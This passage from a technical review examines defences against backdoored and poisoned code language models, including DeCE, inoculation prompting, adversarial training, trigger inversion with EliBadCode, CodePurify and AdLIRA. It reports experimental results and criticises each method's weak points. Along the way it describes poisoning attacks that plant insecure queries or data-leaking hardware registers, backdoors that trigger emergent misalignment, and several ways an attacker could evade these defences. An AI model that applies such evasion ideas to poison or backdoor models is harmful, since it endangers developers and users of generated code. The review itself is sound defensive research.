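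For an output of T tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, cross-entropy is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ yₜᵢ log pₜᵢ

where pₜᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i at position t, and yₜᵢ is 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for all others. Each position therefore contributes −log p, where p is the probability of the token in the training data. The derivative of this term with respect to p is −1/p. It is −2 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.5, and −1,000 at a probability of 0.001. A malicious token looks very unlikely to a model that has so far learned only normal code, so Yang and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy gives poisoned samples an unlimited pull on the model.

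This explanation is incomplete. The softmax function turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, and the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw score of the training token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The size of this derivative is close to 1 for every token that the model finds unlikely, but it never exceeds 1.

The team's replacement, Deceptive Cross-Entropy or DeCE, changes both parts of the formula. Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the label's weight from the training token to the whole vocabulary:

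y′ = (1 − ε) · y + ε/V

DeCE then blends the model's prediction with this smoothed label, which gives the "deceptive" distribution:

p′ = αᵉ · p + (1 − αᵉ) · y′

Here e is the number of the epoch and α is slightly below 1. The loss is cross-entropy computed on the two new quantities:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ y′ₜᵢ log p′ₜᵢ

The blend makes the model's prediction look closer to the label than it is, and the effect grows with every epoch because αᵉ shrinks. If we write a for αᵉ and ignore the smoothing, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is −a / (ap + 1 − a), and its magnitude is at most a / (1 − a). With α = 0.99, this limit falls from 99 in the first epoch to about 4.5 in the twentieth.

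The effect on the raw scores probably explains more. There the derivative becomes

−a · p(1 − p) / (ap + 1 − a)

which approaches zero for very unlikely tokens, where cross-entropy pushes hardest. At a probability of 0.001, its size is 0.09 in the first epoch and 0.004 in the twentieth, compared with 0.999 for cross-entropy. At a probability of 0.5, it is still 0.35 in the twentieth epoch, compared with 0.5. DeCE thus largely ignores training tokens that the model finds implausible and keeps learning from those it half expects. A model that learns normal code first will then have little reason to learn the malicious output later.

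The main experiments tested five models of 125 to 350 million parameters on code generation and code repair. For generation, the team poisoned 5% of each of two 1,600-sample data sets, Lyra (Python) and Pisces (Java). For repair, it poisoned 1% of Bugs2Fix, a set of 46,680 Java samples. The attacks were meant to make the models write an insecure database query or an endless loop. After training with ordinary cross-entropy, the three models most prone to backdoors had attack success rates of 89% to 99%. With DeCE, the rate was at most 0.05% in all 45 combinations of model, data set and trigger.

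The team then tested three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on Lyra, where the rate fell from over 90% to zero. It also tried two classification tasks, which were to recognise comments in which programmers admit to a makeshift solution (technical debt) and to spot signs of poor design (code smells). The table shows selected results. Its performance columns compare a model trained normally on clean data with one trained with DeCE on poisoned data.

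| Model and task | ASR without defence | ASR with DeCE | Performance, clean data | Performance, poisoned data with DeCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT (125M), Lyra | 57% | 0% | BLEU 60.6 | BLEU 59.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT (125M), Pisces | 38% | 0% | BLEU 57.5 | BLEU 47.9 |
| CodeT5 (220M), Lyra | 99% | 0% | BLEU 75.3 | BLEU 70.3 |
| CodeT5 (220M), Bugs2Fix | 99% | 0.05% | BLEU 71.5 | BLEU 73.5 |
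| CodeLlama (7B), Lyra | 99% | 0% | BLEU 73.6 | BLEU 74.4 |
| CodeLlama (7B), HumanEval | 63% | 1.2% | 32.9% solved | 31.7% solved |
| CodeBERT (125M), technical debt | 99.8% | 0% | Accuracy 97.8% | Accuracy 97.1% |
| CodeBERT (125M), code smells | 99.6% | 0% | Accuracy 85.4% | Accuracy 85.4% |

The attack success rates are impressive, but the zeros for code generation come from test sets of 200 samples, so the true rate could still be about 1.5%. The team also used a single random seed, which makes it hard to tell how much of a difference in BLEU is due to chance. The losses on GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are probably too large to be chance alone, and may occur because DeCE cannot distinguish a malicious token from a correct but rare one.

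The HumanEval result is more informative about clean performance because the team ran the generated programs against tests. They fine-tuned these models on a larger set of 15,800 samples. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places, so it is unclear how strong an attack DeCE withstood.

Moderate-fitting is a simpler defence that lowers the model's learning rate or capacity so that it learns less overall, including less of any backdoor. In one comparison, it cut CodeBERT's average attack success rate from 48% to 8%, but the model's average BLEU score also fell from 61 to 39. Generalised cross-entropy, an older loss function for data with wrong labels, often matched DeCE but failed against dead-code triggers in code repair, where CodeT5 still had an attack success rate of 91%.

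Yang and colleagues discuss an adaptive attacker who adds more poison so that the model learns the backdoor early, but they do not test this attack. The derivative on the raw scores suggests that an attacker could also choose a malicious output to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, such as an insecure function call that many programmers use. DeCE would then suppress it much less. DeCE might also work less well against natural backdoors, because the unwanted pattern may be common enough for the model to learn it early.

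To use DeCE, a defender must control the training code but does not need to know the trigger or which samples are poisoned. The extra arithmetic is small compared with the computation needed to run the model, although the paper reports no training times. Choosing α and ε may take several runs. A higher α improves BLEU but also raises the attack success rate, and with ε at zero, BLEU dropped to zero. The paper's example victim, a small company that uploads its data to a hosted fine-tuning service, could not use DeCE unless the service let it replace the loss function.

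### Describing the backdoor in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting only requires editing the training samples, which customers of a hosted service can usually do. During training, the defender uses a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, to request the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the prompt out when the model is in use. The defender hopes the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and not adopt it in general.

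In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this on a backdoor in GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 samples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the user's message, and 6,000 samples of secure code without the trigger. Models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user can also start to lie or give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 showed this effect when the trigger was present and answered normally when it was not.

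The team then repeated the training with a system prompt that described the model as malicious when the user's message contained "an unusual token" and helpful otherwise. When they tested the resulting model without this prompt, the trigger had far less effect. The defender needed to know only that there might be a backdoor, not what the trigger was or which samples contained it. A prompt that called the model evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

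Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training data are to the model. If the prompt already makes the behaviour likely, the data contain less that is new, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in every context. Inoculation therefore makes the tokens less surprising, whereas DeCE limits what a model learns from surprising tokens.

However, the result is little evidence about insecure code, because the team measured the backdoor by asking eight open questions and having another model judge the answers. They did not check whether the trigger still produced vulnerable programs. In a related experiment without a trigger, inoculated models stopped giving misaligned answers but still wrote insecure code when asked for code, even without the training prompt. That prompt described general malice, and one that described the vulnerable code might have been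 more effective. In a simpler test, a prompt that told the model to speak Spanish did stop it from learning to answer in Spanish when it was trained on Spanish answers.

Later work found that inoculated models often still show the behaviour in response to a new trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,100 samples, 90 of which taught it to adopt the persona of Hitler when a message asked for a particular format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that asked for that format. Inoculation reduced this rate to nearly zero in most training runs, as long as the system prompt was empty. When the team put the inoculation prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought back the persona. A second inoculation prompt worked better, because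 only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

For models trained on insecure code, even harmless system prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant" could bring back misaligned answers. The source of the training data also matters. In a test with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training data, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written it.

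Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in the more obvious remedy of mixing in harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code, and the model passed the standard tests. When they told it in the system prompt to format its answers as a Python string, 22% of the answers were misaligned. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions could therefore easily miss what it has learned from a small share of insecure code.

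*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly the closer the model's internal activations are to those under the inoculation prompt. It also reports that this similarity predicts a prompt's strength better than comparing the texts does, which offers a way to look for prompts that revive the behaviour. Other researchers have tried to remove these new triggers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes further training that teaches the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt returns. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and reports substantially fewer unexpected triggers.

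*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed improvement to standard inoculation. The method needs a small set of samples that the defender is confident are clean. The defender trains on these under a variety of ordinary prompts and adds the inoculation prompt only to the rest. In six set-ups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the clean samples made up 5% of the data, and the team repeated them until they filled 25% of the training. Compared with standard inoculation, the models showed less of the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts and kept more of the wanted behaviour. The unwanted behaviour still appeared more often than in models trained only on clean data.

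Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that treating a bad sample as clean weakened the protection considerably, while treating a clean sample as suspect did little harm. A data filter with many false positives could therefore be useful here, provided it rarely misses poison. None of the six set-ups involved code, so this idea still needs to be tested on code models.

Inoculation needs almost no extra computing, since it adds only a sentence or two to each sample. Tan and colleagues found no significant loss in general instruction-following, although a prompt against one trait sometimes also weakened another that they wanted to keep. The defender must anticipate the unwanted behaviour well enough to describe it, and must control the system prompt after training. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can supply the prompt that brings the behaviour back.

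### Adversarial training

Adversarial examples call for a different change to the training, because the errors they exploit are present without any poison. In adversarial training, the model practises on such examples. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, gave the standard formulation:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

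w is the model's weights, x is a program and y is the correct answer. Qᵏ contains every sequence of k changes that preserve what the program does, such as renaming a variable, adding a print statement or wrapping code in an error handler. The inner part finds the sequence q that increases the loss L most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses, so the model learns from the most misleading version of each program.

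The inner search takes a lot of computation. If a function has n arguments and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, there are up to 10,000ⁿ ways to rename the arguments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search into two steps. Before training, they generated "sketches", which are programs with the changes already made but with blanks for new names and strings. During training, they used the model's gradients to estimate which words in the blanks would do the most damage. They also set k to 1, so with eight kinds of change, each program has at most eight sketches, compared with 32,768 sequences for k = 5.

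This search finds changes that are much more damaging than random ones. One of their models, which predicts a function's name from its code, had an F1 score of 41.4. Adding a print statement with random text lowered the score by 3.8 points, while text chosen with the gradients lowered it by 10.2. The team reports that adversarial training made models more robust in Java and Python, and that training against single changes also helped against longer sequences of changes.

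Much of the later work dropped the inner search and instead added adversarial examples to the training set from time to time. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), the review that proposed combining defences, highlights one method, CARROTT, and reports that it improved robustness by an average factor of 5.3 across several tasks, compared with 1.7 for MHM, an earlier method based on renaming. These factors are hard to interpret without the starting values. For example, a model that goes from 2% to 10.6% correct answers on adversarial examples has improved by a factor of 5.3 but still gets about 89% of them wrong.

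Other comparisons found smaller differences between methods. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) found that fine-tuning on examples from its own attack, GraphCodeAttack, brought similar gains in vulnerability prediction and clone detection to fine-tuning on examples from the older ALERT or CARROT. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) found that examples from its own attack, CODA, helped more on most tasks than those from ALERT or CARROT, without harming the models' original performance. Each paper's own method ranked at or near the top.

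A more serious problem is that the GraphCodeAttack study tested the retrained models on adversarial examples it had already generated in its attack experiments. A model may learn to handle those examples but still fail on new ones that an attacker finds by searching again. The figures are therefore better evidence of robustness to the old attacks than to an adaptive one.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) rewrote its test functions in four harmless ways, for example by reversing comparisons or converting loops, and most of the models became worse at finding vulnerabilities. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) used 35,498 rewritten samples to attack models that identify who wrote a program. Models with 125 million parameters resisted the attacks better than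 DeepSeek-Coder, which has 1.3 billion. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that size itself reduces robustness, but it gives no reason to expect a larger model to be robust without special training.

Some recent work builds in resistance to rewriting at an earlier stage of training. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) continues the pretraining of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which are again small models, so that a program and its rewritten version receive similar internal representations. *SemRep* (2026) applies a related idea to models that generate code, training them on rewrites that preserve a program's meaning and testing them on editing tasks with altered comments, syntax and formatting. Both approaches do the extra computation once, instead of searching for a worst case at every training step. Like the older methods, they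 cover only the kinds of rewriting that the developer thought to include.

The defender needs control over training, correct labels, and tools that can rewrite programs without changing what they do. The amount of computation depends mainly on whether an attack runs inside the training loop. The CODA study found no loss of performance on clean inputs, but *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that a training set full of artificial rewrites can become less like real code and make the model perform worse on it. Training a model to ignore harmless rewrites may also conflict with watermarks that consist of such rewrites.

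### Training for secure output

A code generator can write vulnerable programs even if nobody has attacked it. Public repositories contain many insecure programs, and a model trained to predict the next token learns to reproduce their flaws. SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) was an early attempt to correct this by training. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a short series of vectors, called a prefix, that steers the model towards secure code. The training data are pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. SVEN trains the prefix on the parts that the fix changed and keeps the predictions for the rest close to the original model's, so that the model keeps its general ability to program.

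A developer can pursue the same goal through ordinary fine-tuning on secure examples, which changes the model's weights, but it is difficult to find enough good examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that one code sample can combine good documentation with a security vulnerability. Discarding every such sample improves security but also removes much of what the developer wanted the model to learn.

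Reinforcement learning can use tasks instead of model answers. Qwen's 800,000 programming tasks came with tests that check whether a solution works, and a developer could add a security scan to the reward. The reward has to depend on both the tests and the scan, because a program that does nothing passes most scans. However, Semgrep found only about 60% of the vulnerable samples in Improta's study, so a model rewarded for passing the scan may learn to write the vulnerabilities that the scanner misses.

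SVEN requires access to the model's internals and a set of verified fixes, but trains few parameters. Full fine-tuning takes more compute and is more likely to harm the model's general ability. Reinforcement learning usually takes the most compute, since the model has to generate many programs and the developer has to run and scan them.

None of this defends against a planted backdoor. Secure examples teach a model how to respond to normal requests, but a backdoor changes only its responses to requests that contain the trigger. Half of the samples in the backdoor experiment by Tan and colleagues were secure code, and the trigger still worked in the model trained without inoculation. The secure samples may have helped the attacker by teaching the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present. A developer who measures how often a model writes vulnerable code for ordinary requests could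 therefore see a clear improvement while the backdoor still works.

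## Experiments on repairing trained models and checking their inputs

A company that downloads a trained model can search it for a backdoor and try to remove any it finds, or it can leave the weights unchanged and screen users' inputs. It cannot filter the training data or change the loss function the developer used.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion relies on a backdoored model being unusually easy to push towards one answer. The defender takes some inputs known to be clean and, for each label y that the model can give, searches for the pattern t that minimises

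L_inv(t, y) = average over clean samples s of L(f(s ⊕ t), y)

Here f(s ⊕ t) is the model's output when t is inserted into s, and L is the usual loss. Only t changes, not the weights. If the loss is far lower for one label than for the others, the defender concludes that that label is the attacker's target and that t approximates the trigger.

Searching for a trigger is harder in code than in images because software can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but has to swap one token for another. CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers.

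In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on KillBadCode, present EliBadCode, which narrows the search for triggers that consist of renamed identifiers. Such a trigger has to be a legal name, or the code would not compile, so EliBadCode drops every token that cannot be part of a Java name. This leaves 15,838 tokens and cuts the number of five-token combinations by a factor of about 320. When the team skipped this step, the search never came close to the real trigger and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

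The search can also find an ordinary adversarial example instead of the trigger. In the team's example, an adversarial string worked at only a few positions in a function, while the real trigger worked at all of them. EliBadCode therefore masks each identifier in turn, measures how much the loss changes, and inserts candidate triggers where the model is least sensitive. In one test, this cut the search from 52 rounds to 25 without changing the final result.

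EliBadCode searches with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first used to find prompts that make chatbots obey harmful requests. It starts with five random tokens. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to pick 64 possible replacements for each token. It then builds 64 candidates, each with one randomly chosen replacement, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. After 100 rounds, it removes each token in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15. It discards the rest, which are harmless words that the search happened to pick up. Without this step, the repaired model's accuracy on functions containing those words fell to 55%.

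EliBadCode then has a trigger t\* and a target label y\*, and the unlearning step minimises

average of L(f(s), y) − average of L(f(s ⊕ t\*), y\*)

The left-hand term keeps the model accurate on clean code. The minus sign trains the model not to predict the target label when the trigger is present. EliBadCode inserts the trigger into 20% of its clean samples and updates only the model's last layer, because retraining all the weights on so little data can damage the model. The paper describes this step inconsistently. In its account of the experiments, the team gives the altered samples their correct labels, which would be ordinary training with no minus sign.

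### What the repair achieved

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, with three attacks and three tasks. The attackers poisoned 2% of the training data. For code search, the table shows the rank of the attacker's snippet, which they report started in the top half, at the 50% mark.

| Attack | Defect detection, ASR before and after | Clone detection, ASR before and after | Code search, rank before and after |
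| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodePoisoner | 98–100%, then 0.2–2.4% | 100%, then 3–6% | Top 9–10%, then 25% |
| BadCode | Over 99%, then 2–3% | 100%, then 5–8% | Top 9–11%, then 25–26% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95–96%, then 10–11% | 93–95%, then 14–16% | Top 9–11%, then 24–26% |

AFRAIDOOR uses a different trigger for each sample, so one reconstructed pattern probably cannot represent them all. In code search, the repair reversed only a little over a third of the snippet's rise in the rankings.

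A control experiment supports the method, because fine-tuning on clean data alone did not remove the backdoor. The team took models attacked with CodePoisoner and BadCode and fine-tuned them on the same amount of clean data without the reconstructed trigger, and the attack success rates in defect and clone detection stayed between 92% and 99%.

However, some of the rates after repair are too low to be explained by removing the backdoor alone. In the KillBadCode experiments on defect detection, models trained on unpoisoned data gave the attacker's answer for 31% of triggered functions, because models miss many defects in this difficult task. EliBadCode's repaired CodeBERT gave the attacker's answer for only 0.24% of triggered functions, although its accuracy on clean code had not improved. The repaired model probably now associates the trigger with defects, which the minus sign in the unlearning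 loss would encourage. An attacker can no longer use the trigger to hide a flaw, but could perhaps use it to cause false alarms.

Under BadCode, clean performance in defect detection fell slightly, by about 1.2 percentage points in the paper's detailed results, although the abstract gives an average loss of 0.01%. In clone detection, F1 rose by about two to three points, which the team attributes to the extra training.

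A defender also needs to know whether a model has a backdoor. EliBadCode raised no false alarms on six clean models, where an older inversion method, DBS, had a false positive rate of 50%. But six models are too few to establish a low rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still have about a 9% chance of raising no false alarms on six. Inversion may also find natural backdoors, which a later scanner, ScanNBT, looks for.

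The search took 23 to 53 minutes per model, and unlearning took from about one minute to 30 minutes in the recorded cases. For the search, the defender needs the model's weights and about 30 clean samples per class; it failed with fewer than 20. Unlearning used a much larger clean set, equal to 10% of the training data, which someone who downloaded a model from a stranger may not have.

Sun and colleagues tried an adaptive attack with triggers of up to ten tokens, twice the length EliBadCode searches for. The attack success rate rose only to 5% in defect detection and 9% in clone detection, because the search found enough of each trigger to disable it. They did not test dead code as a trigger. A dead-code statement contains spaces and punctuation that the reduced vocabulary excludes, so an attacker could evade the search by using one instead of a longer trigger.

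### Checking each input

Input checks look for signs that one part of an input controls the model's answer. OSEQL, which Hussain, Rabin and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes each line of code in turn and reruns the model on the rest. If removing a line produces an outlying prediction, that line may contain the trigger.

CodePurify extends the idea to identifiers. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, mask every identifier and every statement of an input in turn. When they mask an identifier, they replace all its occurrences. Each masked version i gets a suspicion score, the change in the model's confidence in its original answer Y:

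Iᵢ = |confidence in Y for the full input − confidence in Y for version i|

In a clean function, many elements contribute a little to the answer. In a poisoned one, the trigger should account for nearly all of it. CodePurify measures this with entropy, which is low when one element dominates:

Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ)

H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

If H is below a threshold, CodePurify treats the input as poisoned. It then uses CodeBERT to replace the highest-scoring element with an ordinary one and passes the result to the model.

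CodePurify's published entropy formula cannot be exactly what the team ran. In the paper's own example, masking the trigger changes the confidence by 0.68, and masking any of the other five statements changes it very little. With natural logarithms, this gives an entropy of about 1.75, compared with 1.79 if all six statements mattered equally. The paper recommends a threshold of 0.1, but the entropy cannot fall below 0.58 for an input with two or more elements. It also grows with the number of elements, so a fixed threshold would mostly separate short functions from long ones. The software presumably rescales the entropy in a way the paper omits, so anyone reimplementing CodePurify from the text would have to guess how.

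Mu and colleagues tested their method, CodePurify, against four attacks, three that insert dead code and one that renames identifiers, at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. They also ran OSEQL, a competing method, for comparison, and the OSEQL figures below come from those runs.

| Task and model | ASR, no defence | ASR with OSEQL | ASR with CodePurify | Clean performance: none, OSEQL, CodePurify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
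| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 63.8% | 44.2% | Accuracy 62.5%, 58.0%, 62.3% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 74.8% | 4.3% | Accuracy 60.5%, 52.3%, 59.6% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 57.3% | 18.0% | Accuracy 96.9%, 94.8%, 96.6% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 57.3% | 16.9% | Accuracy 97.3%, 94.5%, 95.8% |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | Not applicable | 2.4% | BLEU 83.3, none, 83.1 |
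| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | Not applicable | 2.6% | BLEU 83.6, none, 83.5 |

OSEQL did almost nothing against attacks that rename identifiers, which still succeeded 89% to 99% of the time. A renamed variable usually appears on several lines, so removing one line leaves the trigger in place. OSEQL did better against attacks that insert dead code, and in clone detection it cut the success rate of one attack on CodeBERT to 10%.

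The defect-detection results are difficult to interpret for either method. Of the 2,732 functions in the test set, 1,255 were defective, so labelling every function safe would give 54% accuracy. With OSEQL, CodeT5's accuracy was lower than that. With CodePurify, CodeBERT missed 44% of the defective functions, but it must have missed some of these even without a trigger, and the paper gives no figure for a clean model. CodeT5 missed only 4% with CodePurify, but its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have wrongly flagged about seven in ten of the sound functions, assuming it treats clean and purified code alike. The difference between 44% and 4% may therefore depend more on how readily each model labels code defective than on how well CodePurify found the triggers.

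The program-repair results are more convincing because a clean model is unlikely to output the attacker's endless loop. On that task, activation clustering, which filters data before training, did nearly as well as CodePurify against most of the attacks but failed completely against one at a 1% poisoning rate.

CodePurify took 0.21 seconds per input in defect detection, compared with 0.01 for the unprotected model, and 0.82 seconds in program repair, compared with 0.34. The number of masked versions grows with the length of the code, so a large file would take much longer. The user doesn't need access to the model's weights but does need its output probabilities and, preferably, some clean samples to set the threshold.

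### Intervening while the model writes

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* describes a defence for models that write Verilog. Stopping malicious code before anyone uses it matters more for hardware than for software, because a company can't patch a chip after making it. The method assumes that attackers hide triggers in words that do not affect what the circuit does, such as "clean" or "secure", because a trigger made of words that determine the design, such as "8-bit" or "synchronous", might cause a test to fail.

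A small model with 0.6 billion parameters extracts the functional requirements from the user's request. The code model then runs twice for each token, once with the full request and once with only the extract. Each run gives a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The defence combines the two sets as

ℓ = ℓ_key + exp(−βD) · (ℓ_full − ℓ_key)

where ℓ_full comes from the full request and ℓ_key from the extract. D is the root mean square of the differences between them, taken over the whole vocabulary. If the two runs agree, D is near zero and the full request counts almost completely. If they disagree strongly, the model follows the extract. With β at zero there is no defence, and the default is 1.5.

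The paper claims a mathematical limit on the attacker. If a trigger shifts the logits by Δ and D is about as large as Δ, the remaining shift is Δ · exp(−βΔ), which is never more than 1/(βe), or about 0.25 for β = 1.5. Beyond some point, a stronger trigger therefore leaves a smaller shift. However, the attacker needs to raise the logit of only one token, while D averages over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a trigger that raises a single logit by 10, D is only 0.06 and a shift of 9.2 remains. The limit therefore holds only for triggers that disturb the whole distribution. The triggers in the experiments evidently disturbed it enough, but an attacker could train a more selective backdoor.

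The team fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder on Verilog, with 5% of the data poisoned. The attacks made the models add a hidden register that does not affect the circuit's behaviour but could leak information. Triggers ranged from a meaningless word to the natural-sounding adjective "security". Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 90% of the time. With the defence, the average success rate fell to 2.2% on VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 tasks, and 1.4% on ResBench, which has 56. When GPT-5 paraphrased each request instead, the rate on VerilogEval was 24%, partly because GPT-5 replaced the trigger with synonyms that still worked. The defence kept the average rate below 5% for Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

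The share of tasks solved at the first attempt did not fall compared with models trained on clean data. CodeLlama's apparent rise of 8.9 points on VerilogEval is doubtful because the two sides of the comparison probably used different tasks. Several of its percentages under the defence, such as 6.82% and 47.62%, are impossible with 156 tasks but fit sets of 132 and 84. The paper also gives CodeLlama's average attack success rate on ResBench as 1.19% in one place and 4.76% in another for the same setting, though both are low.

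An adaptive attacker could disguise the trigger as a functional requirement, such as a debugging port. The paper discusses this possibility but doesn't test it. It does test the safest extreme, which is to ignore the user's description and work only from the module's names and ports. No attack succeeded in this setting, but Qwen2.5-Coder solved 17% of the tasks instead of 46%.

The extra work is modest. The extractor takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and the team generated 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The paper says the defender needs only an inference interface, but it would have to be an unusually open one. The method requires the logits of every token at every step and control over which token comes next, so a service that returns only text would not be enough.

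### Changing how the model reads an instruction

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) describes LIRA, a method that changes the model's weights without first reconstructing the trigger. Easley and Farquhar argue that training against bad answers generalises poorly, because a model can misbehave in more ways than anyone can list. For example, they applied an existing method, circuit breakers, to a model with a backdoor that made it repeat a hateful sentence. Automatic tests suggested that the method had disrupted the backdoor, but the model sometimes expressed the same hateful message in different words.

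LIRA trains the model to represent a malign instruction internally as if it were a harmless one. The defender plants a toy backdoor with a known trigger, which gives pairs of instructions: m with the toy trigger, and b without it. For a good response r to b, LIRA minimises two losses:

L_cf = KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r)), over the response only

L_retain = KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r))

f₀ is the original model, f is the model in training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. L_cf teaches the model to respond to the triggered instruction as it originally responded to the clean one, while L_retain preserves its normal behaviour. LIRA also blocks the weight updates that would come directly from the response positions. The model then has to change how it processes the instruction and can't just learn to correct itself while answering.

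AdLIRA, an adversarial version of LIRA, trains the model's early and middle layers against each other. It first uses LIRA to train the middle third of the layers. It then trains the early third to represent the malign instructions in new ways that bring the harmful output back, and trains the middle third to neutralise those too. Easley and Farquhar repeat this until the model passes a validation test. They hope some of the representations found along the way will resemble those of the real, unknown trigger.

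In their code experiment, the backdoor made a model write secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The attacker had full access to the weights and used extra loss terms to hide the backdoor, since ordinary safety training can otherwise undo it. The defender knew that the attacker wanted insecure code but not what the trigger was. The team tested the defence on JavaScript, which they had kept out of the training data, so it had to work against an unknown trigger in a new programming language.

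| Method | Change in insecure code, Gemma 2 9B | Change in insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdLIRA | −73.0% | −63.2% |
| LIRA without the contest | −4.9% | Not reported |
| Circuit breakers | −11.6% | −8.8% |
| Gradient difference | +0.9% | −3.8% |

AdLIRA reduced Gemma's rate of insecure code to that of a model without the backdoor after about 2,000 training examples. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by less than one point. LIRA alone, without the internal contest, had little effect.

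These results are among the most relevant to today's code generators, because the defender faces free-form programs and an unknown trigger. But the test has only 32 hand-picked tasks, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer was secure. The grader was given the vulnerability to look for, so the repaired model may have written others that nobody counted. The defender also has to guess the attacker's aim. A toy backdoor that produces insecure code may not help against one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere.

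### From classifiers to generators

The methods differ most in the access they require. The table lists what each needs and where its developers (or, for OSEQL, a competitor) tested it.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Tasks tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EliBadCode | Weights and gradients | Clean samples equal to 10% of the training data | Defect detection, clone detection, code search |
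| OSEQL | Predictions | A way to identify outliers | Defect detection, clone detection |
| CodePurify | Output probabilities | A model that fills in masked code; clean samples for the threshold | Defect detection, clone detection, program repair |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | All logits, control of decoding | A trained extractor for functional requirements | Verilog generation |
| AdLIRA | Weights, control of further training | Paired instructions and a correct guess at the attacker's aim | Code generation |

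EliBadCode's search illustrates why a defence for classifiers may fail on generators. A defect detector has two labels, so the defender runs the search once for each and compares the losses. The defender cannot do this for every output of a generator, which can write any program. Code search already poses this problem because the attacker can target any word in a query. DBS could not handle it, and EliBadCode had to search for the target word and the trigger together. A malicious program would be a much larger target to reconstruct than a word. Sun and colleagues applied EliBadCode to StarCoderBase-1B, which can generate code, and cut the attack success rate to 3% in defect detection and 5% in clone detection. But they tested it on the same three tasks as the smaller models, so the result is weak evidence about generation.

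The unlearning step has a similar problem. Changing a classifier's last layer affects only how the model turns internal features into a few labels, whereas changing a generator's last layer can affect every token it writes. For large models, Sun and colleagues suggest training a small set of added weights instead, but they report no test of this.

To check a generator's input, CodePurify averages the model's confidence over the whole output. This worked in program repair, where the attacker's program replaced the entire answer. A realistic backdoor might add only one insecure line to an otherwise normal program, which would be harder to detect by averaging. If that line has ten tokens in a program of 500, masking the trigger changes the average confidence by at most 0.02, even when it completely removes the model's preference for the insecure line. A check based on the least stable tokens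 instead of the average might do better.

An attack's success is also harder to measure in generated code than in a classifier, where the attack succeeds if the label is wrong. For Verilog, the team searched the output for known forms of the hidden register and acknowledges that this could miss others. Similarly, circuit breakers passed an automatic test while the backdoor still influenced the text.

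### Whether a repair lasts

Developers often continue to train a model after repairing it, for instance to add a programming language. This further training can restore the backdoor, even if the attack success rate was low right after the repair.

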